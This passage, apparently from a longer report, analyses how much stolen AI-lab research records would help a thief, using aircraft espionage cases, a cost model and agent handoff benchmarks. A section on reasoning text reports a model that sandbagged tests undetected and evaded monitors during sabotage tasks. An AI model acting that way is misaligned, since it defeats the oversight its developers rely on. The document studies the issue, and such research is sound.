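| --- | --- | --- |
| Concealed: people hold back a trick, or an article has no room for it | A data-cleaning step that the published paper omits | Yes, if an agent ran the step |
| Mismatched salience: the expert doesn't think to mention something, and the learner doesn't think to ask | The team always shuffles its data in an unusual way | Yes, but perhaps with no sign that it matters |
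| Ostensive: people can show it but not describe it | What a healthy loss curve looks like | The numbers are there, but the expert's eye is not |
| Unrecognised: people do the right thing without knowing that it matters | An old version of a software library happens to round numbers safely | Yes, if the records include software versions |
| Uncognisable: people do it without knowing how | A feeling that an idea deserves another month | Mostly no |

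AI research differs most from laser building in the fourth row. No Canadian physicist would have measured every wire in the room and published the list, but software can automatically record every library version and setting, including those nobody suspects are important. A thief can rerun the whole collection without knowing which part makes it work. Collins's laser builders also didn't know which details mattered, which is largely why they needed contact with a working machine. With software, a complete enough copy of the files is nearly equivalent to that machine.

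Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers stressed the judgement they had learned over years from older colleagues and from comparing their predictions with test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all design work stopped for long enough, people might lose the ability to make such weapons even if the documents survived.

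They also pointed out that countries with access to earlier work had not repeated it quickly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its copy in August 1949, about four years later. The Manhattan Project had taken just under three years from its start in August 1942 to its first test.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of the Soviet effort went into building reactors and producing plutonium, which no description of a bomb could have replaced, so we can infer little from the dates about how hard the documents were to use. The copy also worked on its first test. Factories working from stolen aircraft designs also had plenty of hard work left to do. In all these cases the thief had to make physical things out of materials that he might not have. For an AI laboratory, the nearest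 equivalent to those materials is its chips, and a thief who has enough of them can test a stolen method by running it.

### A model of value and delay

The evidence suggests that a stolen trove (a large batch of research records) saves the thief some work, but he still has to spend time and money before he can use it. A small model shows how these fit together. It uses six quantities:

- **L** is the thief's lag in months before the theft, meaning how long ago his victim's methods were as good as his are now.
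- **u** is the usable share, the part of that lag that the records can close for him.
- **d** is the delay in months while he reads, tests and adapts the records.
- **C** is the cost of that work.
- **g** is the yearly gain from better algorithms, so that g = 3 means that the same chips achieve three times as much after a year.
- **B** is what he spends on computing each year.

Assume that without the theft he would improve at the same pace as his victim and stay L months behind. Assume also that he makes no other progress while he works on the trove. The victim moves d months ahead in that time, so afterwards:

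Lag after the theft = (1 − u) × L + d

Months gained = u × L − d

Months convert into computing power through g. A gain of twelve months at g = 3 makes his chips three times as productive. A rough value for a year's use of the trove is then:

Value = B × (g^((uL − d)/12) − 1) − C

Suppose a thief is 18 months behind, spends $1 billion a year on computing, and needs six months and $100 million to apply the stolen records. With g = 3, his lag before the theft puts him 5.2 times behind in effective compute (computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms).

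| Usable share | Lag afterwards | Still behind by | Value of the trove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 6 months | 1.7 times | $1.9 billion |
| Half | 15 months | 3.9 times | $0.2 billion |
| One third | 18 months | 5.2 times | A loss of $0.1 billion |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a rate of 3 times per year for 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a six-month delay leaves even a thief who can use everything they stole about 1.7 times behind, because 3^(6/12) ≈ 1.7.

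Ignoring the cost, the thief gains only if the usable share, u, is greater than d ÷ L. If he is 18 months behind, he needs to use more than a third of the trove. If he is eight months behind, he needs to use more than three quarters, or he would do better to continue his own research. Stealing from a close rival may therefore not be worthwhile. A thief who is further behind can gain from a smaller share, but the lack of experience that put him there will probably make u smaller and d longer.

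A thief also needs chips. Without a computing budget, he spends C on the trove and B is zero, unless he can sell it. Falling behind on hardware sets him back further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with the threefold annual gain from algorithms, this makes about fifteenfold a year, so a thief who is six months behind on both is almost four times behind overall.

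In the model, every month of know-how stays valuable for the same length of time, but real insights vary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some may give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. If a thief needs six months to put stolen know-how to use, anything that other laboratories will publish within that time should not count towards the thief's usable share.

### If progress has sped up

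The threefold rate is an imprecise estimate of the average over a period that ended in 2023. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a central estimate of eight months for algorithms to halve the computation needed, within a range of about five to fourteen months. A six-month delay leaves the thief needing 1.3 times as much computation at the slow end of that range and 2.3 times as much at the fast end.

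In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, stolen algorithms would be a factor of two behind after six months. He gave no calculation and was arguing for restricting chip sales to China, but he can see research that outsiders cannot.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled by October 2026 suggests even faster progress. If algorithms alone had gone from improving threefold a year to twice that pace, they would improve ninefold (3²) a year, and a six-month delay would leave the thief behind by a factor of three. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, he would be behind by a factor of two to five. This conversion is crude, because METR studied only one company and measured improvement on tasks, which also depends on computing and data.

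When progress is faster, the same delay leaves a thief further behind, but he also has much more reason to steal. If he can use all the stolen records and goes from 18 months behind to six, he gains twelve months, which is worth a factor of three at the old rate and a factor of nine at the new one.

The delay may not stay at six months. If agents can test and adapt stolen methods as quickly as they develop new ones, the thief's d shrinks along with everyone else's working time. One theft also gives him only a snapshot, so if his own research is slower than his victim's, the gap opens again once he has used up what he stole. In Zander and Kogut's study, innovators were harder to catch when they kept improving their products, and a laboratory can hope for the same protection after a single break-in. But a thief who still has access to the files can take the next month's records as well.

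## What stolen aircraft designs did and did not give the thieves

The closest precedent for a bulk theft of research records is the theft of aircraft designs. Aircraft makers spent decades moving their designs from paper into computer files, and from about 2008 Chinese hackers copied large numbers of those files from American companies. Some of the thefts led to court cases, so there is unusually good evidence of what the thieves took and how they chose it, but much less evidence of what they gained.

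### What went into the files

In the 1960s, stealing the plans of a whole aircraft meant photographing or carrying away tens of thousands of sheets of paper. Boeing designed the 777, which first flew in 1994, entirely as three-dimensional computer models, and companies scanned the paper drawings of older aircraft so that engineers could find them on a server. Hackers later stole files on the C-17, a large American military transport, including scanned drawings with their revisions and the signatures of the people who approved them.

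Aircraft files specify the shape of each part and its tolerances, meaning how far its dimensions may vary. They also record materials, wiring, pipe layouts and test results. A competent factory could learn from them exactly what to make.

The stolen files contain much less about how to make the aircraft. Suppose a drawing calls for an aluminium part one metre long, accurate to 0.02 mm. Aluminium expands by about 0.023 mm per metre per degree Celsius, so a part that warms by ten degrees during cutting grows by 0.23 mm, more than ten times the tolerance. An experienced machinist lets the part cool before measuring it. Nobody needs to put that on the drawing, because everyone who works from it already knows to do this.

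Engines depend even more on this kind of knowledge. Some turbine blades work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, and survive because the maker grows each one as a single crystal with fine cooling channels inside. A model of the blade gives the position of every channel, but learning to cast most blades without flaws takes years of practice, and much of what people learn stays in the foundry.

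### How Su Bin sorted the C-17 files

Su Bin was a Chinese businessman with a home in Canada, whose company sold equipment for aircraft cables. He worked with two hackers in China, whom American prosecutors identified as military officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* describes how they divided the work. A hacker broke into a company's computers and emailed Su lists of the files he could reach. Su marked the ones worth taking, and the hacker went back to copy them. Su then translated some of the stolen documents into Chinese, and all three men wrote reports explaining the value of the material.

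On 21 January 2010, one of the hackers sent Su lists of C-17 files and asked which were important. Within five days, Su returned a 1,467-page list with 146 files and folders highlighted. At least 19 had "test" or "testing" in their names, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). He also showed some stolen files to experts in China to find out whether anyone there had seen them. Prosecutors argued that without him the hacker would have wasted time downloading useless files and breaking into the wrong companies.

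The security analyst Carr (2014), in *Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC*, concluded from the criminal complaint that Su's group picked target companies according to the research priorities of its potential customers. He argued that a company can therefore guess which of its files a foreign state will want by reading that state's published research plans.

In their own report, quoted by The Washington Times (2019), the hackers claimed to have taken 630,000 files in 85,000 folders, 65 gigabytes in all, including drawings of the wings, tail and engine mountings and a set of flight-test documents. They said the operation had taken a year and cost 2.7 million RMB (about $393,000), or about 62 cents a file. The aircraft had cost around $40 billion to develop.

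The hackers had reason to exaggerate their success because they wanted more funding. An FBI agent who worked on the case warned that "the success and scope of the operation could have been exaggerated" (Paganini, 2014, *Chinese Executive charged of hacking on Boeing and other defense contractors*). The agent also had no proof that any of the stolen data was classified.

The court dealt with a much smaller set of documents. Prosecutors estimated the loss from just seven C-17 manuals, multiplying their pages by the hours Boeing typically needed to write a page and by a rate of $200 an hour. This gave about $1.9 million, or $1.5 million on the most cautious assumptions. The defence's expert, who had not read the manuals, estimated $742,000. All three figures are estimates of what the manuals cost to write. The manuals could have been worth far more to a Chinese aircraft factory, or close to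 nothing if the factory already knew what was in them.

A grand jury had indicted Su on five counts. He pleaded guilty to one, conspiring to break into computers and export military data without a licence, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. His plea established that the group had stolen files and meant to sell them, but the court did not have to decide whether anyone in China had built anything with them.

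### The F-22 and F-35 documents

The same group took documents about two American stealth fighters, the F-22 and the F-35. In April 2010, one of the hackers emailed Su photographs of a screen showing a presentation about the F-22's missile launcher, which ejects missiles carried inside the aircraft, since missiles hung under the wings would show up on radar. The engineer Nicolas DeSimini had written the presentation with a small team for a training session in 2004. It ran to more than 140 pages, with annotated three-dimensional pictures, circuit diagrams and the tolerances of some parts. DeSimini told the court that a reader could use it to reconstruct much of the original engineering. The FBI had five images from it, so it is uncertain how much of the rest the hackers took.

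DeSimini's team wrote the presentation for maintenance crews who did not know the launcher, so they explained things that a design file would leave out. Those explanations made it more useful to a thief than the drawings alone. An agent's handover notes are useful to a thief for the same reason.

The F-35 document was a flight test plan that had taken about 60,000 working hours to write, or some 30 years of one person's time. It listed how many aircraft the company would build for testing, how many hours they would fly, and which instruments and techniques the testers would use. In 2012, Su worked on a version that was partly in Chinese. Prosecutors argued that a document like this is valuable beyond its individual figures because it shows a rival how the company approaches a problem. This argument is stronger for transcripts of automated AI research, which record the approach step by step.

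John Korstian, the engineer who led the writing of the plan, compared it with the copy in Su's email. Most of the English text seemed to match, but the copy had pictures of a modified Boeing 737 that did not exist when his team finished the plan in August 2001. Su's group had evidently obtained a later version. The U.S. Department of Justice admitted that it did not know which company's computers some of the files had come from, because several contractors worked on the same projects and shared documents.

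Su's case probably covers only a small part of what thieves took from the F-35 programme. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor at the American National Security Agency, and published in January 2015 attributed a much larger theft of the aircraft's design data to Chinese hackers. Those documents are intelligence assessments that no defence lawyer had a chance to challenge.

### Xu Yanjun and the engine blades

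Engine know-how was harder to get from a server, and an officer of China's Ministry of State Security tried to get it through a person. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) charged the officer, Xu Yanjun, with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. His target was GE Aviation, an American company that makes its engines' front fan blades from carbon-fibre composite instead of metal.

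Xu arranged for a GE engineer to give a talk at a Chinese university, then asked him for technical details of the blades and a list of the files on his work laptop. Like the hacker who wrote to Su, Xu wanted to see which files existed before deciding what to take.

By that point the company and the FBI were controlling what the engineer sent. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, when he travelled there to meet the engineer. An American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. Prosecutors proved what Xu had tried to obtain, but the trial gives no reason to think that GE's method of making the blades reached China.

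Other thefts may have given the thieves more. According to the security company CrowdStrike, as reported by Fortune (2019), Chinese intelligence officers, criminal hackers, security researchers and company insiders stole technology between 2010 and 2015 that helped China build its C919 airliner. But when the C919 began carrying passengers in 2023, its engines came from a joint venture between GE and the French company Safran.

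### Why China had not caught up by 2019

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) use China's difficulties to argue that theft of this kind matters less than most officials fear. They say that weapons have become so much more complex that imitating them no longer saves much time or money. They compare China's attempt to match American stealth fighters with Imperial Germany's attempt to match HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that had made older ones obsolete. Germany's first equivalent entered service in 1909, three years after the original, while China was still struggling despite having far better access to foreign data.

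They argue that Germany already had the shipyards, steelworks and gun makers it needed, while China lacked the equivalent for stealth fighters. According to The Diplomat's (2019) summary, a country needs the right industrial base before it can use a stolen design, and that base becomes harder to build as technology becomes more complex. The first country to develop a technology may therefore keep its lead longer than in the past.

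In The Washington Post, Gilli and Gilli wrote that stolen data help most when the thief is "almost there". They also gave examples of how hard the last steps are. The final tenth of the work on the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, accounted for 40% of the cost. Even the original maker can lose the ability to take those steps. The United States once made a secret material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, stopped, and then had great trouble making it again because the new process removed an impurity that nobody had known was essential. The impurity's role is an example of Collins's unrecognised knowledge, which the makers lacked even though they owned all the documents.

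Two cases are not many, and they differ in more than complexity. Germany was one of the leading industrial powers in 1906, whereas China began its stealth programme well behind in engines, electronics and materials. China's slow progress may therefore reflect its starting point as much as the difficulty of the technology. If so, copying should become easier for China as its industry improves. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, warned that China might match American military technology, something the Soviet Union never did.

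### The record since

Events since 2019 have supported the critics more on airframes than on engines. China had the J-20 stealth fighter in service by 2017. It showed a second, the J-35A, to the public in 2024, and launched the naval version from an aircraft carrier the following year. Outsiders can't tell how well either would do against an F-22 or F-35, because the relevant measurements are secret. But China now builds stealth fighters in quantity, sooner than most readers of the 2019 article would have expected.

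| Chinese aircraft | Theft that people link to it | First flight | Engines it first relied on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J-20 stealth fighter | F-22 documents, 2010 | January 2011 | Russian |
| J-35 stealth fighter, as the FC-31 prototype | F-35 documents, by 2012 | October 2012 | Russian |
| Y-20 military transport | C-17 files, 2010 | January 2013 | Russian |
| C919 airliner | Suppliers' technology, 2010–2015 | May 2017 | American and French |

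All four aircraft relied on foreign engines at first. China eventually fitted its own engines to the J-20 and a later version of the Y-20, about a decade after each aircraft's first flight. The thieves had wanted engine data too, so if stolen files had been enough, the engines should not have lagged so far behind the airframes.

The dates also limit how much the stolen files could have helped. The hacker photographed the F-22 launcher presentation nine months before the J-20 flew, far too late to affect its shape, though perhaps in time to help with a launcher. China began the Y-20 in about 2006, so the C-17 files arrived roughly halfway between then and its first flight. The engineers had presumably settled the general layout by that point, and the drawings would have been most useful for details such as how to route the pipes or how much error to allow in a part.

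Stolen designs can save the thieves time without giving them a new ability. Suppose the C-17 files removed a quarter of the work that remained on the Y-20 in January 2010. The plane flew three years later, so without the files it would have taken four. China would still have built a large transport, a year later and at greater cost. The theft would have given China a new ability only if its engineers could not have solved some problem without the files, and nobody has shown that for any of the aircraft in the table.

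In *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, Kidwell, the historian of the US Air Force's investigative branch, which worked on the case, says the stolen files saved China a lot of time. Kidwell writes that they let China reverse-engineer many C-17 components and save money on research and testing, although much of the information was neither classified nor sensitive. It is plausible that such files were useful in combination, since thousands of dull documents can together describe a whole system. But Kidwell gives no example of a Chinese part that came from a Boeing file. Neither does The Washington Times, which puts the savings in the billions and mentions how closely the Y-20 resembles the C-17.

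A Chinese aircraft's resemblance to the C-17 is weak evidence that its designers used stolen files. Anyone can photograph a C-17 at an air show, and engineers who need an aircraft that can carry tanks and land on short runways tend to choose a high wing, a wide body and a rear ramp. Proof would require a detail found only in the files, such as an odd tolerance or a copied mistake, and an investigator would have to take the Chinese aircraft apart to find one.

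Even with that proof, it would be hard to separate the effect of theft from everything else China was doing. It bought Russian aircraft and engines, hired foreign designers, trained many engineers and spent heavily for decades. Each of these also helps a country use stolen documents, so any time saved may come from the files, the engineers who could read them, or both. The people who know what the files contributed work in Chinese design offices and have no reason to say. It is also unclear whether the government directed the hackers, who sometimes sounded like freelancers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

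On this evidence, bulk theft probably gave China a head start on many detailed design problems but helped little with work that depended on manufacturing skill.

### How AI research differs from aircraft

A thief with a perfect copy of a C-17 drawing still has to make the part, and his factory may not be able to cut the metal precisely enough. Much of the know-how that protected aircraft makers was in this step from file to object. The step is far shorter in AI because an AI laboratory's product is software. A thief can run a perfect copy of a training program, though he may have to adapt it to his own chips, which he can do mostly by editing code.

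A stolen training method also takes less work to test than a stolen aircraft design. Korstian's team needed 30 person-years just to plan the F-35's flight tests. A thief can try a stolen training method on a small model overnight and compare the result with that of his own method. If it fails, he has lost some computing time. He can therefore test many doubtful finds, whereas an aircraft maker has to be fairly sure that a part is right before it flies.

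AI resembles aircraft mostly in its hardware. Advanced chips come from factories with tolerances far tighter than Boeing's, and a country that can't make or buy such chips faces the barrier that Gilli and Gilli describe. But a laboratory doesn't have to make its own chips, just as the makers of the C919 didn't have to make its engines. Once it has enough chips, its position is more like that of Imperial Germany, which had its shipyards ready before it set out to copy the Dreadnought. A victim of theft can take less comfort from that comparison than from China's experience with stealth fighters.

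Su's role would also be easier to fill in a theft of automated research records. He chose the files, translated them and explained why they mattered, and his group depended on one man who knew aviation, spoke both languages and was willing to commit the crime. A language model can already translate and summarise, and a model good enough to do research can presumably judge which stolen experiments are worth repeating. The aircraft thieves could not copy the machinists who normally worked from Boeing's drawings, but a thief with a capable research agent has the same kind of reader that the research records were written for.

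AI research records go out of date much faster than aircraft designs, which is the main difference in the victim's favour. A test plan that Lockheed Martin and its partners finished in 2001 was still worth translating in 2012, and air forces fly transport aircraft for decades. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a three-year-old AI training recipe needs 27 times as much computing power as a current one to get the same result. The thief therefore has to come back for new records. That was not very difficult at Boeing, where Su and his partners had access for three years before anyone discovered them, according to an extract from Jim Sciutto's book *Shadow War* that OODA Loop published.

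## Can anyone use the records without the agent that made them?

Suppose a thief finds a note in a stolen folder that one agent left for the next: "March recipe with new loader, peak 3e-4 holds on cluster B, 2% better. Don't use with the old mix." The next agent would know what to do with it, but the thief would have to find out what the March recipe was, what the old mix contained and which measurement improved by 2%.

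The note depends on things that may not be in the folder, such as the loader, a program in the laboratory's code base that feeds training text to the chips. The record of a change to the loader lists the lines that an agent removed and added, which mean little without the rest of the file. A thief who has the transcripts but not the code can recover only the parts of the code that agents opened while they worked.

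The laboratory's shorthand is a smaller obstacle, since other stolen files may explain it. But a thief who works out that "cluster B" is a set of chips and "the old mix" is a body of data may still have neither.

Records are also easier to use for the model that wrote them. An agent may leave out details that a copy of itself could fill in but a weaker model might not be able to. Instructions that work well for one model may work poorly for another.

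A learning-rate schedule shows how the cluster and the data can both get in the way. The learning rate is the step size, and the schedule sets how it changes during a run. Suppose the laboratory trains on 1,024 chips, each handling eight documents at a time, so that every step uses 8,192 documents. After a short warm-up, the step size falls in a straight line from 0.0003 to zero over 200,000 steps. (These numbers are invented.)

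A thief with 256 similar chips can fit only 2,048 documents into a batch. Under one rule of thumb, he should cut the step size in proportion to the batch size, to 0.000075. Under another, he should cut it in proportion to the square root of the batch size, to 0.00015. If the laboratory never trained with a batch that small, he can't tell from its records which is right. He can avoid the question by adding up the gradients from four batches before each step, which keeps the schedule intact but makes the run take four times as long.

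The data are harder to work around. If the thief has half as much text as the laboratory, he runs out after 100,000 steps, when the step size is still half its peak and the model has not settled. He can compress the schedule to 100,000 steps. But if his text is also dirtier than the laboratory's, a peak that was safe for the laboratory may make his loss jump, and he will need trial runs to find a new peak, which is the kind of work whose results he hoped to steal.

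### Rebuilding research from papers and code

Researchers have measured how well agents can rebuild a project from part of its materials. *PaperBench*, an OpenAI test (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024 and asked them to reproduce the results by writing all the code themselves, without looking at the original code. The team worked with the papers' authors to break the job into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model judged which ones each attempt had met.

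The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work (best of three attempts), while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The team also gave the agents a sheet of clarifications from each paper's authors. A thief can't ask the authors, but the authors' transcripts would probably answer many of the same questions.

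Scores have probably risen a lot since then, though the evidence is thin. LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, lists only one *PaperBench* result, 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test also has an easier version that grades only the code. With the same setup, o1 scored 24.4% on the full test and 43.4% on the easier one, so the 63.5% can't be safely compared with the early scores without knowing which version it came from.

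Agents do much better when they have the code and data. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether they can get a published project running and answer questions about its results, using 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The first agent built for it solved 60% of the tasks at the easiest level. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a short introductory file, but no instructions for setting up the software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.6% of the tasks at this level and GPT-5 solved 26.7%.

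In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 15 errors in that level's tasks and 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut, and they repaired the level. On the repaired version, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks, and several other agents solved 97.4%.

Part of the improvement came from the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and manages its work. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the repaired tasks in one scaffold and 94.9% in another. A thief with a strong model but a poor scaffold could therefore wrongly conclude that the stolen records were useless.

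The tasks are easier to reproduce than the work in a stolen folder would be. They come from a website that hosts projects in working order, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) notes that this favours research that others can already reproduce. In some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data. A laboratory's experiments may also depend on internal tools that the thief lacks, and need far more chips than a benchmark does.

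A thief has an advantage over agents in the benchmarks, though, because his records include the results he is trying to reproduce. If a log gives a loss of 2.31 after 10,000 steps and his own run gives 2.90, he knows something is wrong. This check would be valuable because agents are bad at judging their own reproductions. In Nadgir and colleagues' repeated runs, agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating successes from failures.

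A thief's staff would also benefit from using an agent. In a small randomised trial on 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people with an agent reproduced results in less than half the time people took alone.

### Filling in the judgement

A thief's agent may also have to make research decisions that the records don't explain. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this kind of judgement. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, but not made public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips.

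The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with only logistical help. They also began with ideas similar to those of the original authors. But the original authors graded the resulting papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways. Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work, but neither paper came close to acceptance.

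These results suggest that a thief's agent would find it easier to get a stolen experiment running than to decide which to run next. They also cast doubt on the value of recorded failures. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. A thief who trusted "tried this, no effect" in such a record might drop a good idea. He would be safer checking how large the experiment was, which he could do with a full transcript but perhaps not with a one-line summary.

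One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, complained that his agent's paper was "riddled with irrelevant engineering details", but those details could be useful to a thief who wanted engineering know-how.

### Taking over from another agent

Published papers are a poor stand-in for stolen records because they omit most of the work. In a study of what papers leave out, Liu and colleagues added up the cost of 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. Failed exploration made up 90.2% of the cost, and a published paper would have left out all of that exploration. Tests in which one agent takes over another's unfinished job are closer to a thief's situation.

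In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) had an agent start on 75 real software problems and interrupted it at a total of 181 set points. A second agent then took over the half-changed code. In some runs it had only the code, and in others it also had the first agent's full transcript. The first agent always used Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, while the second used Qwen, Google's Gemma, or Devstral from the French company Mistral.

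| Second agent | Solved with code only | Solved with transcript too | Typical steps, code only | Typical steps, transcript too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 99 | 41 |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 49 | 21 |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 175 | 73 |

The transcript cut the work by more than half, even for models from other companies. When KC and Budathoki had each of the three models go first, the transcript saved steps in all nine pairings. Short notes saved less, 20% to 46% of the steps.

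But the transcripts did not make weak agents strong. In the 110 cases where the first agent had stopped before fixing the problem, successors given only the code fixed it 14% to 24% of the time. With the best hand-over materials, they fixed it 24% to 28% of the time. As with the C-17 files, stolen work may save a thief time without giving them a new ability. These successors had the whole code base, so the test can't show how well a thief would do without it.

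*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a new model would stay consistent with an earlier model's decisions and work. Six models continued work by GPT-5 on 739 artificial tasks. With the full history, they met about nine in ten of the individual requirements, but met every requirement in only 42% to 58% of tasks. With only the most recent part of the history, the share of tasks in which they met every requirement fell to between 28% and 45%. This matters for training recipes, where one missed requirement can spoil the run.

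The best evidence on notes comes from *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026). Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player must set two dials to match a pair of lamps and then press two buttons in the right order. The rules of each game fit in 300 characters, and an agent that read them almost always won.

Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents. Each played one round and left a 300-character note for the next. With most of the models, the full chain did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds. Between 19% and 48% of what the models learned from experience did not get through the notes.

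Most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. Agents tended to leave out odd results they couldn't yet explain, so the next agent had nothing to compare with its own odd result. When agents could read the full record of earlier rounds, their 300-character notes were much better. On the 12 games that Liu graded for GPT-6.1 Sol, these notes gave 47% of the rules correctly, against 24% for ordinary notes.

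Memory files are less attractive to a thief than their size suggests, because they may omit whatever the laboratory's agents had not worked out. A thief who has the transcripts can write his own summaries, and he might notice a pattern across several projects that no single agent at the laboratory could see.

Liu also tried giving each new agent the full record instead of a note. On the games where notes had lost the most, a new agent did about as well as the agent that had played the earlier rounds itself, and with GPT-6 Astra it did slightly better. The record contained only the screens and actions, not the first agent's reasoning, so at least in these games a new agent needed neither the original agent nor its explanations.

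In each game, the starting position changed every round, so agents could reuse a rule but not a particular sequence of moves. A thief with different chips and data faces a similar problem. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, 65% of the statements in its notes described a single round, and only 16% were true rules that held in every round. Stolen records may likewise contain many settings that worked once but few reasons that apply elsewhere.

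Liu's games are tiny, and the successor was always the same model as its predecessor, whereas a thief may not be able to use the model that made the records. Liu does not claim that losses of this size would appear in real work.

Following another model's reasoning may also be a separate skill. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted helpful or misleading steps into the reasoning of 15 open-weight models and found that training for high benchmark scores didn't ensure that they could handle either kind. A thief's model would have an easier job, because it could check the stolen reasoning as a document instead of continuing it as its own.

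No published test appears to have used an AI laboratory's own records. The benchmarks that *NatureBench* (2026) surveys, including new ones for materials science and the Large Hadron Collider, all start from published papers. The takeover tests used public software problems or invented tasks. How much a real thief would benefit is therefore still a guess.

### Can a thief trust the reasoning text?

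The reasons given in a transcript's chain of thought may not be the real ones, even though they make it look like the most valuable part. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, as the title of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) suggests.

Much of what a thief wants from the records is useful even if the agent's stated reasons are false. Suppose an agent writes that it halved the batch size because memory was short, when it would have halved it anyway. The settings file still contains the new batch size, and the log still contains the result. False reasons matter more when the thief wants to adapt the recipe. If he has plenty of memory, he may restore the old batch size and undo a change that was helping for some other reason.

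Newer models may also reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour was harder to detect by reading its chain of thought. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. It could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

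Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. The findings weaken the laboratory's monitoring more than they reduce the records' value to a thief, because a model that leaves out evidence of cheating still has to put the step size into a command, where a thief could read it.

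A change in how models are built could leave even less of their reasoning in the records. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before writing each token. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

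If that happened, transcripts would still contain commands, code and results, but few reasons. Liu's successors did well with a record like that, but they were working out only a handful of rules. A thief trying to learn why a laboratory dropped one line of research for another would need the reasons more.

Even text that a model writes for people can be hard to follow. Kirgis and colleagues had to ask their agents to rewrite both papers because the first versions were inscrutable. David Africa, who graded one of the rewritten papers, still found it "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done". He had the finished paper and months of experience with the question, while a thief without that experience would probably rely on the logs and code.

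### Fragments, or a puzzle that a good agent can finish

Stolen records may lose most of their value without the laboratory's code, data, machines and staff, because they are only fragments of a system. But it is also reasonable to think that a thief with an agent about as good as the laboratory's could fill the gaps.

| Situation | If records are fragments | If a strong agent can fill the gaps |
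| --- | --- | --- |
| The thief has transcripts but no code base | He gets little to run | He rebuilds the missing code at modest cost |
| He moves a recipe to his own chips and data | He repeats most of the tuning | A few short trial runs are enough |
| He gets a better model a year later | The old records are still mostly useless | The old records become more useful, apart from what has gone out of date |
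| He has the transcripts but not the summaries | He struggles to find the reasons | He writes better summaries than the laboratory had |

The evidence favours the second view for engineering. Agents can already run most well-packaged code, and a transcript saves a successor a lot of work even when a different model wrote it. The first view is stronger where the missing piece is a fact. A good agent can write a new loader because it knows what loaders do, but it cannot work out which documents were in the laboratory's data mix if that information isn't in the stolen files. Judgement falls somewhere between the two, and the rejected NeurIPS papers suggest that mid-2026 models could not yet supply it.

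A laboratory could test this by taking the records of one of its finished projects, removing the code base and the data, and giving the rest to a rival's publicly available model on a different cluster. If the original project took 20 days of agents' time and the rival's model needed five to match its result, the records would have saved three quarters of the work. Repeating the test with the code restored, and then with the data restored, would show which of the two the laboratory most needs to keep separate from its transcripts.

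## Reading stolen files in bulk with language models

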